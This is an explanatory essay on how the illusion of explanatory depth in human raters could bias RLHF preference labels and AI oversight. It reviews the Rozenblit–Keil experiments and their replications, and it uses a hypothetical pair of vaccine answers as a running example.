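# Illusions of explanatory depth in human feedback raters and their effect on AI oversight

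## How human ratings train AI models, and what it is to overestimate one's understanding

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers pay or ask people, called raters, to compare or grade an AI model's answers, then train the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. Ratings also help developers judge whether a finished model is any good, so they are part of oversight, in which people check an AI system's behavior closely enough to correct it. Both uses depend on raters being able to tell good answers from bad ones, or at least noticing when they can't. There is some reason to doubt that they would notice. Since a 2002 experiment by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, researchers have repeatedly found that people believe they can explain how things work in more depth than they really can, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory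 depth. Few people have tested directly whether raters have the same illusion about the AI answers they judge.

In a hypothetical rating task, someone asks a model why a vaccine still protects people years after the injection, and a rater has to choose between two answers.

> Answer A: The vaccine contains a dead or weakened germ. Your immune system reacts by making antibodies against it. Many of those antibodies break down over time, but the reaction also leaves memory cells behind. If the real germ turns up, these cells make new antibodies quickly.

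> Answer B: Think of a vaccine as a training camp. Your antibodies meet a harmless copy of the enemy, study its shape and commit it to memory. Years later these veterans are still on patrol, so they can recognize the real germ and strike before it makes you ill.

B is the nicer read, but it is wrong about the one thing the user wanted to know. It says antibodies store the body's memory of a germ, when memory cells do that. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *How do vaccines work?*, describes memory cells that stay alive after the body has defeated the germ, and the science news site Live Science adds that many of the antibodies break down while those cells remain. If B were right, the memory would disappear along with the antibodies. The error is easy to miss, partly because WHO also compares antibodies to soldiers, each "trained to recognize one specific antigen" (the part of a germ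 that the immune system reacts to).

### From a comparison to a trained model

Suppose the rater picks B. The record of that choice is a preference label.

Before raters see anything, developers usually take a model that can continue text and train it further on examples of good answers, so that it responds to questions instead of rambling. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the next steps. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, people compare them, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and developers use its predictions to train the first model.

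Recording a rater's judgment as a comparison discards information. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from early work at the AI company Anthropic, with no tie option. In that early work, as in other projects, developers then reduced the rating to a binary signal for training, so weak and strong preferences for the same answer received the same label. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is often incorrect. The rater only has to prefer it to the alternative shown, and sometimes every answer shown is wrong.

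The second model, the reward model, reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way of modeling paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. The reward model gives the two answers the scores r_A and r_B. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point for A gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to every score would change none of the predictions. A high score therefore means only that raters are likely to prefer the answer to lower-scoring ones, not that it is true or even good.

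Training adjusts the reward model to minimize −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all the labeled pairs. For a single pair, this quantity is large if the model currently scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one, and close to zero if it scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one. So when our rater picks B, training raises B's score relative to A's, by an amount that depends on how badly the current scores predicted the label. In this standard form, the amount does not depend on how sure the rater was or whether the rater understood either answer, because neither appears in the formula.

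In the last step, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. The reward model now replaces the raters' judgments, so if enough raters chose answers like B, it can give polish high scores. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers usually repeat this process in production and keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

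Lambert's core intuition for why training on human ratings should work is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This is often true. Plenty of people who can't write a decent poem can pick the better of two. It is less obviously true of explanations. To reject B, a rater needs a particular piece of knowledge about antibodies, and they would need much the same knowledge to write A.

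People also compare answers in this way to evaluate finished models. On Arena, a popular public site, users see answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. AI graders now do some of this work, even more in evaluation than in training, mainly because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. Some research supports having AI graders label most of the data and people label the difficult items. If this becomes normal, human raters will spend more of their time on the answers that are hardest to judge.

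Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while the reverse is true of AI labels. But an illusion that many raters share would bias human labels too, by pushing them in the same direction.

### What a rater can be wrong about

A rater who picks B may be wrong about how immunity works. They may also be wrong about B's reasoning, including which causes and effects B describes and whether its steps support one another. And they may be wrong about their own ability to tell whether B is right. Each of these errors can occur without the others.

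An immunologist who is working quickly may know that memory cells do the remembering, but still misread the answer because she takes "commit it to memory" as a figure of speech. A careful reader who knows no biology may follow B's argument and still be wrong about the body. He can restate each step, and the argument is coherent, because antibodies that learned a germ's shape and stayed on patrol for years would protect you if they existed.

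The careful reader may or may not recognize his own limits. He might think that B makes sense but that he couldn't tell if it were false, in which case he is ignorant of immunology but right about his limits. If he instead takes the ease with which he followed B as a sign that B is correct, he has overestimated his ability to judge it.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to measure both felt understanding, which is how well a person says they understand something, and demonstrated understanding, which is how well they can explain it, make predictions from it or answer test questions about it. The careful reader might rate his understanding six out of seven, then wrongly answer yes when asked whether the body's memory of the germ is gone once the antibodies have broken down.

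Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, found something close to this in students rather than raters. They made two videos about force, matched for length and comprehensibility. One was correct, and the other taught common misconceptions, such as the idea that a moving object stores force until it runs out. They randomly assigned 149 physics learners, most of whom knew little about the topic, to watch one of the videos. They expected the misconception video to give learners a stronger belief that they had understood. The belief was equally strong in both groups, but learners who watched the misconception video had more misconceptions and less correct knowledge. A learner's sense of having understood therefore didn't indicate which video they had seen. A rater is in a somewhat better position than these students, who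 each saw only one version, because someone who reads A and B side by side can at least notice that they disagree about what happens to the antibodies.

The illusion that psychologists usually study also differs from the one that would matter most for ratings. The classic experiments ask people how well they understand something, such as a zipper, but don't ask them to grade an explanation of it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) lists nine overlapping illusions of understanding, with separate entries for the illusion of explanatory depth and for a listener's belief that an explanation is correct and complete. A rater could have either illusion without the other. For example, someone who admits that she couldn't explain immunity might still trust B's explanation of it.

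*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that the illusion of explanatory depth leads users to overrate their ability to evaluate AI answers. This is a reasonable guess, but the survey doesn't test it on raters. A person who overrates their grasp of immunity probably also overrates their ability to grade answers about it, but the zipper experiments don't establish this.

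### Ignorance, overconfidence and the Dunning–Kruger effect

The illusion of explanatory depth is the false belief that one understands something better than one does. It differs from ignorance, since two people can know equally little about something and only one of them may have the illusion. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton et al., 2023) illustrates why the difference matters with a coffeemaker: admitting that you don't know how to use it is better than breaking it.

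General overconfidence is harder to separate from the illusion. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) splits it into three kinds. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student who got three quiz questions right thinks he got five. Overplacement is wrongly thinking one did better than others, as when a student thinks she came top of the class but half of it beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. When people give ranges that they are 90% certain contain the right answer, such as for the length of the Nile, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

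The illusion of explanatory depth is a form of overestimation that varies with the kind of knowledge. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024) summarizes the 2002 research as finding that people overestimated their knowledge of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, movie plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) describes the overestimation as absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and stories. General overconfidence alone would not explain these differences, because it should make people overrate their knowledge of capital cities about as much as their knowledge of zippers.

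People tend to overestimate how well they did on any hard task, and Moore and Healy can explain this without assuming a special flaw in anyone's thinking. After a quiz, a person has only a rough sense of how it went, so they sensibly guess somewhere between that impression and what they expected beforehand. If the quiz was harder than expected, the guess comes out too high. Writing down how a zipper works is hard, so some of the apparent illusion of explanatory depth could be this ordinary effect. That still leaves unexplained why people seem to predict fairly well how they will do on capitals, but poorly how they will do on mechanisms. This contrast suggests that a trivia quiz would be a bad way to find out which raters know their limits. A rater could be well calibrated on dates and capitals, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right, but badly calibrated on why vaccines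 work.

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill in an area to overestimate their ability in it. Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested people on humor, grammar and logic, and found that those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. They proposed that people who lack a skill have trouble noticing because noticing requires the same skill. Researchers dispute the size of the effect. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (2024) reviews objections to the usual method, which sorts people into quarters by test score and compares each quarter's scores with its self-estimates. Some people land in the bottom quarter through bad luck, which lowers their scores but not their self-estimates, so their self-estimates look inflated.

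The two effects call for different precautions, however that dispute is resolved. If overestimation were mainly a problem of the least skilled, a company could test its raters and drop the bottom quarter. But according to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, researchers have reported the illusion of explanatory depth in experts as well as novices, so hiring better-qualified raters might reduce the problem without removing it.

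### Raters who know they are lost

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that RLHF assumes each rater has a preference and that the rating task captures it. But decades of survey research suggest that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant, and that the pattern of answers changes substantially when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

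A rater who knows they are lost on the vaccine question can use such an option, look up memory cells, or ask for someone with a biology degree to take the item. If the interface forces a choice, they can only guess, and raters who guess will choose A about as often as B. A rater who wrongly thinks they understand sees no reason to skip the item or look anything up, and submits a confident label for B. In the training data, that label looks exactly like one from a rater who did understand the question.

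It may also get past some of the obvious checks. Ghafouri and colleagues propose to find empty answers by looking for inconsistency, for example by giving a rater the same item again in a later session. That should catch raters who are guessing, but one who sincerely finds B more convincing will probably choose B again. They worry mostly about judgments of value, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral, and accept that raters are likely to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, which is how the vaccine pair looks to a rater who believes B.

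## The Rozenblit–Keil experiment and its replications

Psychologists have a standard test for the illusion of explanatory depth. They ask people how well they understand a familiar object, have them explain it, and then ask again. On average, people rate their understanding lower the second time. This fall is called the rating drop, and it is usually what researchers mean when they report the illusion. Many of the participants were students, and none of them graded AI answers, so anything these experiments imply about feedback raters is an inference.

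### The 2002 procedure

Rozenblit and Keil first taught their participants to use a scale from 1 to 7. Without this training, one person might give a 5 to mean "I can use it" and another to mean "I could repair it", which would make their ratings hard to compare. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, describes the training materials as an explanation of how a crossbow works, with pictures of what someone could explain at a 1, a 4 and a 7. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a can opener and a zipper, without having to justify their ratings.

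Participants then had to write a step-by-step causal explanation for four of the items. For a zipper, "You pull the tab and the teeth lock together" gives only the first and last events. A proper explanation would describe how the Y-shaped channel inside the slider brings the two rows of teeth together at an angle, so that each tooth can slot between its neighbors on the other side, and how a wedge in the slider pushes the rows apart again on the way down. After writing each explanation, participants rated their understanding of the item again.

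Next, participants answered a question that they could only get right if they understood the mechanism. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, who later followed the same procedure with a hand pump, asked how pulling up the handle makes air enter the chamber. Participants then rated their understanding again and read a brief expert explanation. Finally, they gave two more ratings, one of how well they had understood the item before the explanation and one of how well they understood it after.

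The extra steps can lower the ratings of people who still overrate their understanding after writing an explanation. Someone can be pleased with a poor explanation, but they are less likely to stay pleased once they can't answer a simple question about the pump or once they read a good explanation. For this reason, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz compared the first rating with the one that followed the question. Most later researchers leave out the extra steps and compare the ratings from just before and just after the writing.

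Participants rated themselves lower after explaining than before. Other researchers later calculated the size of the drop from the second and third of the 2002 studies, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* gives their result as a Cohen's d of 0.49. Cohen's d expresses a difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary:

d = (average first rating − average later rating) / standard deviation

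If the standard deviation is 1.4 points, which is about what later researchers have found on this scale, a d of 0.49 means a drop of about 0.7 points. Someone who gave themselves a 4 for zippers might now say a little over 3. They still think they know something about zippers, but less than they had thought.

Rozenblit and Keil used the same measure to contrast mechanisms with other kinds of knowledge. The drop was much smaller for facts and movie plots than for mechanisms, and there was no drop for procedures. Later experiments have supported only part of that contrast.

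### Replications with devices, policies and bicycles

Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, repeated the experiment three times, with 607 people in total, to test whether power makes the illusion worse. In the first experiment, some participants imagined choosing a flatmate from a pool of applicants, which made them feel powerful, and others imagined urgently needing a room in an unattractive apartment. The second experiment used job applications, and in the third the researchers measured how powerful people generally felt.

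Power had a very small effect on the rating drop. The experiments are more useful here because five trained judges also read each explanation and scored the writer's understanding on the same 7-point scale, so we can compare demonstrated understanding with the self-ratings.

| Experiment and group | First self-rating | Self-rating after explaining | Judges' score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: devices, powerful | 2.61 | 2.10 | 2.14 |
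| 1: devices, powerless | 2.53 | 2.33 | 2.53 |
| 1: procedures, powerful | 4.43 | 4.22 | 3.88 |
| 1: procedures, powerless | 4.24 | 4.28 | 4.20 |
| 2: devices, powerful | 3.33 | 3.13 | 3.41 |
| 2: devices, powerless | 3.45 | 3.14 | 3.54 |
| 3: devices, everyone | 4.22 | 3.82 | 2.92 |

Self-ratings for devices fell in all three experiments. Self-ratings for procedures, such as cooking pasta or driving from Bamberg to Nuremberg, did not change significantly. Both results agree with those from 2002.

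The drops are smaller than the original ones. By the formula above, they are about 0.2 standard deviations in the second experiment and 0.3 in the third. Körner and colleagues describe the overall effect as medium to large because their statistic compares each person with themselves and so leaves out differences between people. Both descriptions are fair, since the drop is small relative to those differences but too consistent to be due to chance.

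Wilson lists studies that also found the illusion for political policies, historical and economic issues, and mental health disorders, which are closer than zippers to what people ask AI models about. Children have the illusion too. Candice Mills and Keil (2004) found that second and fourth graders lowered their ratings of how well they understood mechanical devices after trying to explain them, but did not do so for procedures.

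According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, Matthew Fisher and Keil found that university graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own training, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. This is slightly odd, since Rozenblit and Keil had found the illusion with everyday objects such as zippers. Perhaps people already suspect that they don't understand WiFi. Fisher and Keil did not test whether their result holds for raters. If it does, a physicist who grades physics answers would still catch more errors than a layperson, but might be too confident about the answers she misjudged.

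In her 2006 experiments with bicycles, Rebecca Lawson asked 81 people, most of whom rarely or never cycled, to rate their knowledge of how bicycles work, and then tested it. They added the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame to a sketch, then tried to pick the correct version of each from four pictures. In the drawings, 44% made at least one mistake that would have seriously impaired a real bicycle. The most common was a chain looped around both wheels, which would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Poor drawing skills can't explain much of this, since 40% also picked at least one wrong picture.

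Lawson told a second group of 94 people in advance that she had no interest in how well they drew, and that she wanted them to think about what the pedals and chain do, why the frame has its shape and how a bicycle steers. They rated their knowledge a little lower than the first group had, at 4.2 compared with 4.6, but they made no fewer mistakes. In the drawing, 60% made at least one, more than in the first group, although Lawson attributes most of the increase to a different mix of people. The warning may have made them more modest, but it could hardly have helped them remember where a chain goes if they had never paid attention to one. Among 68 keen cyclists, who got no warning, only 9% made a mistake in the drawing.

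### Explaining one thing lowers ratings of another

The usual interpretation of the rating drop is that explaining something exposes the gaps in your knowledge of it. You start to write down how a zipper works, get as far as the teeth, and get stuck. If this is all that happens, your rating for zippers should fall but your rating for how snow forms should not, because you have learned nothing about snow.

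Meyers and colleagues tested this in three preregistered experiments, with 240, 327 and 264 people. Participants rated their knowledge of six items, wrote an explanation of one, and rated all six again. Their ratings fell for the item they had explained and also for the other five; for example, people who had tried to explain a zipper reported knowing less about snow.

In two of these experiments, some participants copied out a text instead of writing an explanation. Their ratings of their own understanding also fell, though by less than the ratings of participants who wrote explanations. The usual interpretation is that ratings fall because people try to explain something and fail. The drop among participants who only copied is hard to reconcile with this, since they had not tried to explain anything.

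Copying may still have taught people how much detail a real explanation contains, since Wilson describes the text as a ready-made explanation. The expert explanation near the end of the 2002 procedure does much the same. People may also suspect that their first answer was too generous when a researcher asks them the same question twice in ten minutes. Whatever the reason, an experimenter who only compares ratings before and after explaining will attribute the whole drop to explaining, though some of it would have happened anyway.

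Wilson has doubts about how Meyers and colleagues collected the second ratings. In the 2002 procedure, people rated an item again immediately after explaining it, and saw only that item. Meyers and colleagues showed all six items on one page, which may have encouraged people to compare them. Wilson had completed a version closer to the original before learning of theirs. Participants rated twelve devices and explained six. Wilson expected ratings to drop less for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones, but they dropped more.

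In a second experiment, Wilson brought people back after a week. The effect of the first session had only partly lasted, and it extended to devices they hadn't seen before. When they wrote explanations again, their ratings fell by more than they had the first time.

It may be sensible for doubt to spread in this way. Someone who rated their understanding of zippers a 5 and then couldn't explain one probably has reason to doubt their 5 for helicopters too. But they may also lower their ratings for things they understand well. This limits what a rating drop could reveal about an individual AI answer. A rater who failed to explain answer B might also lose confidence in answer A and every other answer they had graded that morning.

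Meyers later proposed that both kinds of doubt occur, in the thesis *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*. In this model, people who fail to explain something notice gaps in their knowledge of it and temporarily feel less knowledgeable about most other things.

The best evidence for treating the two effects as separate comes from the quality of the explanations, which Meyers had ChatGPT score. The more people had overrated themselves on an item, relative to how well they then explained it, the more they lowered their rating of it. Meyers found no such relationship for the items people had not explained. So the drop for an explained item, such as a zipper, seems to reflect something about the person's knowledge of that item, whereas the accompanying drop for an unexplained item, such as snow, looks more like a general loss of confidence.

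This account doesn't fit Wilson's results very neatly. Both effects should lower the rating of an item that people have explained, so that rating should fall at least as far as the others. Perhaps it didn't because writing a passable explanation of a can opener reassures people about can openers but not about anything else.

The thesis also complicates the contrast between mechanisms and other kinds of knowledge. Meyers found no illusion for common procedures, as Rozenblit and Keil would have predicted, but did find one for the plots of familiar movies. When Meyers added common procedures to the design of two earlier experiments, the illusion disappeared. The reason is unclear, but perhaps people who have just thought about how to do something ordinary use the scale differently when they rate their understanding of a speedometer. If the drop in ratings depends this much on the other items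 on the list, comparing its size across experiments with different lists is risky.

### Lower ratings without milder opinions

Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that explaining how policies work can also make people less sure of their political beliefs. They asked people to explain how complicated policies, such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, would produce their effects. Afterwards, people said they understood the policies less well, and they took more moderate positions on them. Giving reasons for or against a policy, without explaining how it worked, did not make people more moderate.

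*Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) describes three attempts to replicate this apparently easy way to reduce political extremism, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. As in the original study, participants reported understanding the policies less well after explaining them. But their positions remained just as extreme, and they favored their own political side just as much.

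None of the key effects was statistically significant. Crawford and Ruscio also checked whether the effects they found were so small that the original experiments would have had little chance of detecting them, and all but one were.

In the same experiments, Crawford and Ruscio reproduced two well-known findings: people hold a belief more strongly after justifying it, and they favor members of their own group. Their methods could evidently detect a change in attitude, so it is hard to blame these failures on inattentive participants or clumsy questions.

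Steven Sloman, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, and Marc-Lluís Vives proposed in 2022 that explaining makes people more moderate only under certain conditions. This could reconcile the two sets of results. But Crawford and Ruscio had followed the original experiments closely, so the right conditions must be fairly easy to miss. For now, the effect on felt understanding is much better established than the effect on attitudes.

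This matters for raters because a preference label is closer to an attitude than to a rating of one's own understanding. A rater who had to explain answer B might admit to understanding it less well than they had thought, and still choose it. But people care much less about which of two vaccine answers is better than about their politics, so they may change their minds more easily. The political experiments don't show which is more likely.

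### Objections to the rating drop as a measure

#### Rating the same thing twice

Wilson discusses regression to the mean as a rival explanation of the illusion. People rarely give exactly the same rating twice. Some people's first ratings are too high or too low by chance, and their second ratings will tend to be closer to the average.

Regression to the mean does occur, but it can't easily explain the drop in ratings. It brings high ratings down and low ratings up, so it doesn't lower a whole group's average unless the researchers selected the people or items with the highest first ratings. There is also no sign that people were just drifting toward the middle of the scale. In the first experiment by Körner and colleagues, the ratings for devices started at about 2.6, well below the midpoint of 4, and fell further, while the ratings for procedures started above the midpoint and hardly moved.

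The procedures also make it unlikely that people lower their ratings whenever someone asks them again. But the copying experiments are evidence that something other than explaining can lower the ratings of devices. To estimate the effect of explaining, researchers should therefore subtract the drop among people who only copied a text. The remainder will be smaller than the drop most papers report.

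#### Reading the question differently

A more serious objection is that people may be answering two different questions. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. Similarly, a participant who sees "zipper" on a list may think about whether they can use one and what it is for, and give themselves a 6. When the experimenter then asks for the mechanism, they give themselves a 3. Both ratings are fair, and the participant's opinion of their own knowledge might not have changed.

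Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this idea on 83 undergraduates. Some first rated how well they generally understood each object, as in 2002, while others first rated how well they understood its physical and mechanical workings. With the more specific wording, the drop in ratings shrank for the zipper and disappeared for the hand pump. Averaged over both objects, the wording changed the size of the drop by 0.6 standard deviations. That is more than the whole effect that other researchers calculated from the 2002 studies, though the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

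Silk-Eglit and Kurtz concluded that much of the illusion comes from this mismatch between the questions. There are two reasons to be careful about calling the illusion a misunderstanding of the question. First, both groups had already worked through the examples from the 2002 study, so they had seen what a deep explanation looks like before they rated anything. Second, people might understand the question and still answer it badly. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that overconfidence may come from swapping a hard question for an easier one. Someone who concludes that they know how a zipper works because they know how to use one has read the question correctly and still has the illusion, which the more specific wording may have helped them notice.

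The experiment can't fully separate these two possibilities, since both predict that clearer wording will lower the first rating. The remaining drop for the zipper is easier to interpret, because those participants knew that the question was about mechanism and still gave themselves ratings they later lowered. A rater who reads "How well do you understand this answer?" could similarly confuse following the answer with being able to tell whether it is true.

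#### Changing one's mind about oneself

The rating drop is the difference between two self-reports. A large drop means that someone has changed their opinion of their own understanding, but we can't tell from it whether the first opinion was wrong or whether the second is any better.

The table of results from Körner and colleagues contains an example of each problem. In the third experiment, people first rated their own understanding at 4.22, and judges rated their explanations at 2.92. After explaining, people lowered their ratings to 3.82, which closed less than a third of the gap. In the second experiment, the judges' scores were slightly higher than people's first ratings, so by this measure there was no illusion to correct. People lowered their ratings anyway and ended up further from the judges' scores.

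However, judges can score only what participants write, and a bored participant may know more than they write. The researchers promised shopping vouchers to the best performers in the second experiment, but gave them out regardless of performance in the third. This might partly explain why the explanations in the third experiment fell so far short of people's self-ratings, although its participants were also twice as old on average as those in the second, who were mostly students.

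Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had also suspected that people know more than they manage to explain. To draw out that knowledge, they asked some participants to think of objects similar to the zipper or the pump and describe the similarities and differences before explaining how it worked. The explanations stayed shallow, and participants' ratings of their own understanding fell further. The experiment tested only one way of helping people, but the results give little support to the idea that they had good explanations in mind and merely failed to write them down.

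The judges' scores also raise a question about the contrast between devices and procedures, because people who felt powerful in the first experiment overrated their knowledge of both by similar amounts. They rated themselves 0.47 points above the judges for devices and 0.55 points above them for procedures, while both gaps were close to zero among people who felt powerless. Yet only the people who explained devices lowered their ratings significantly afterward.

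If this is right, the 2002 contrast may partly reflect whether people notice the gaps in their explanations. Someone who writes down how to cook pasta might leave out a step and still feel satisfied, while someone who writes about a sewing machine gets stuck and knows it. Körner and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and it comes from a single experiment with 163 people, so it is a reason to measure procedures more carefully but not yet to abandon the contrast.

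In Lawson's bicycle study, by contrast, people performed badly but their ratings barely changed. The first group's ratings went from 4.6 to 4.5 and those of the group with the warning from 4.2 to 4.0, and neither change was significant. Drawing a bicycle differs from explaining one, because someone who confidently draws the chain around both wheels leaves no gap that would alert them to the mistake. A researcher who looked only at the rating drop would have seen almost no sign that about half of the people had drawn a bicycle that wouldn't work properly.

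People who claimed to know more about bicycles tended to make fewer mistakes, with correlations between about 0.3 and 0.5 in strength, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Correlations of this size are strong enough to predict that the more confident half of a group will do better on average, but too weak to tell whether a particular person who gives themselves a 6 knows where the chain goes.

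## What makes people feel they understand an AI's answer

When a researcher asks people to rate how well they understand a zipper, they usually answer within seconds, without testing themselves by trying to explain one. According to research reviewed in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, they rely on cues such as how familiar something is and how easily they can think about it. These cues are often good enough, since most people do understand bicycles better than particle accelerators. They mislead when something strengthens the feeling of understanding without adding much knowledge, and an AI answer could do this in several ways. Psychologists haven't settled which cues matter most, and Meyers and colleagues think several mechanisms may contribute. The evidence comes mostly from students and online volunteers. Some of them judged AI answers, but none of the experiments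 were designed to study working raters.

### Knowing what something does

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Jeffrey Zemla and Daniel Corral) tested whether people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. In the study, 329 undergraduates rated how well they understood how 41 devices work, on a 7-point scale. Some students saw a picture of each whole device, such as a stapler, and others saw it with its parts exposed. The average rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for devices with their parts exposed. The gap appeared for every device except the spray bottle.

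The pictures may have reminded students to think about mechanisms. They may also have shown students parts they didn't recognize, which is a good reason to lower a rating. To rule out this second explanation, Zemla and Corral replaced the pictures with unrelated true-or-false statements, one for each device. Some of the 381 students judged statements about mechanisms, such as whether scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. Others judged statements about purposes, such as whether people use alarm clocks to wake up on time, and a third group judged none. The average ratings were 4.84 for the mechanism group, 5.10 for the purpose group and 5.11 for the group that judged no statements.

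Students who judged statements about purposes gave the same ratings as those who judged none, so people may think about purposes by default. But the effect in this experiment was only about a quarter of a point, compared with more than a point for the pictures, so unfamiliar parts may explain much of the first result. The statements about mechanisms were also harder, which could have lowered students' confidence. Neither experiment tested how much students understood, so we can't tell whether those who saw whole devices overrated their understanding or those who saw the parts underrated theirs.

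Zemla had studied the wording of the question in 2010, with Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer. The illusion was smaller when they asked people how well they understood how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work than when they asked how well people understood how the pen works. This agrees with what Silk-Eglit and Kurtz found for zippers and pumps. In another experiment, Alter and colleagues first had people explain either why or how they do everyday things, such as getting dressed. This changed the size of the illusion but not people's first ratings. That result fits the theory poorly, because thinking about purposes should inflate the first rating.

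The confusion can't be the whole cause, because Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for tides and earthquakes, which have no purpose. The illusion was at most slightly weaker for these than for devices.

A rater could easily mistake an AI's description of what something does for an explanation of how it works. For example, "Memory cells help your body respond faster next time" describes what the cells achieve but not how they do it.

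Technical terms may have a similar effect. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarizes other causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed. One is that people who can name the parts of a system tend to assume they understand the whole. An answer that mentions antigens and plasma cells gives readers those names. Another is that people can't easily tell when an explanation is complete. A question about the capital of Peru is fully answered once you name the city, but an explanation of immunity has no such clear end point. A neat concluding sentence might make an answer seem complete when an important step is missing.

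### Ease of reading

Psychologists call the feeling that something is easy to process "fluency". According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people who find material hard to process usually study it for longer and expect to remember less of it. They do remember less, so fluency is a sensible cue to how well they will remember the material. But a text can be easy to read either because the reader knows the subject or because it is well written.

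Other pleasant features of a presentation can mislead people. Zemla and Corral describe an experiment in which people who had watched a video of a pilot landing a plane were more confident that they could land one themselves than people who had not. A professional pilot called the video "100% useless". In another experiment, people felt they understood a neuroscience finding better when it came with pictures of brain activity than with a bar graph of the same information.

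AI models are good at writing text that is easy to read. They can define terms, break an argument into short steps and find a comparison for almost anything. Answer B, for example, uses a training camp. Most readers already know what happens at one, so they can follow the answer without learning anything about antibodies. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) argues that instant, fluent AI answers remove, especially for novices, the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check. This is plausible for raters, but the review is about AI users in general.

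Some people seem to rely on such feelings more than others. Psychologists measure this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. If soup and crackers cost $4.50 together and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers, many people say that the crackers cost 50 cents, when they cost 25. Zemla and Corral cite an experiment in which people who did badly on such puzzles had a stronger feeling of understanding the mechanism in a flawed scientific report than people who did well. A rater reading answer B is in a fairly similar situation. In Zemla and Corral's own experiments, people who did badly on the puzzles also felt they understood devices better, but only in the first experiment, so it would be premature to select raters with these puzzles.

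### Having the answer at hand

People also seem to mistake information they can look up for information they know. Medical Xpress' *Internet inflates internal knowledge* (2015) describes experiments in which Fisher, Goddu and Keil had some participants search the internet to confirm their explanations of things like zippers, and told others not to search. Both groups then assessed their own knowledge, and those who had searched rated theirs higher.

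Adrian Ward found that this confidence can be unwarranted. People who had used Google on one test expected to do better on a second test without it than people who had not used Google, but they did no better, according to the British Psychological Society.

Speed seems to be part of the reason. McCombs School of Business' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are* reports that the extra confidence disappeared when Ward gave people a slowed-down Google. Perhaps people who have to wait for an answer are more likely to notice that it came from somewhere else. Hamilton and Qi (2023), in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, also attribute the inflated confidence to how easily people retrieve answers. *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a dissertation with nine experiments, adds that searching inflates confidence only when the search environment offers certain cues.

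A chatbot is at least as convenient as a search engine. It answers the exact question within seconds, and the user often never sees a web page that would remind them of the source. A rater doesn't even have to ask, because the answer is already on the screen. If she forgets what memory cells do, she can look back at answer A.

A rater doesn't have to recite an answer to judge it. But if everything she knows about antibodies comes from answer B, then when she checks B against what she knows about immunity, she is comparing B with itself, and it will fit perfectly.

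The reputation of AI models could add to people's feeling that they understand an answer. Zemla and Corral mention evidence that people feel they understand something better when they learn that scientists understand it. That research didn't address whether people gain confidence from an AI model in the same way.

### Feeling that one ought to know

People may also base ratings of their own understanding on what they think they should know. Christian Gaviria and Javier Corredor reported in 2021 that the illusion was larger for topics people thought were more desirable to understand. In *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they tried to replicate this and to find out whether the pressure to know affects ratings through quick intuition or slower thought.

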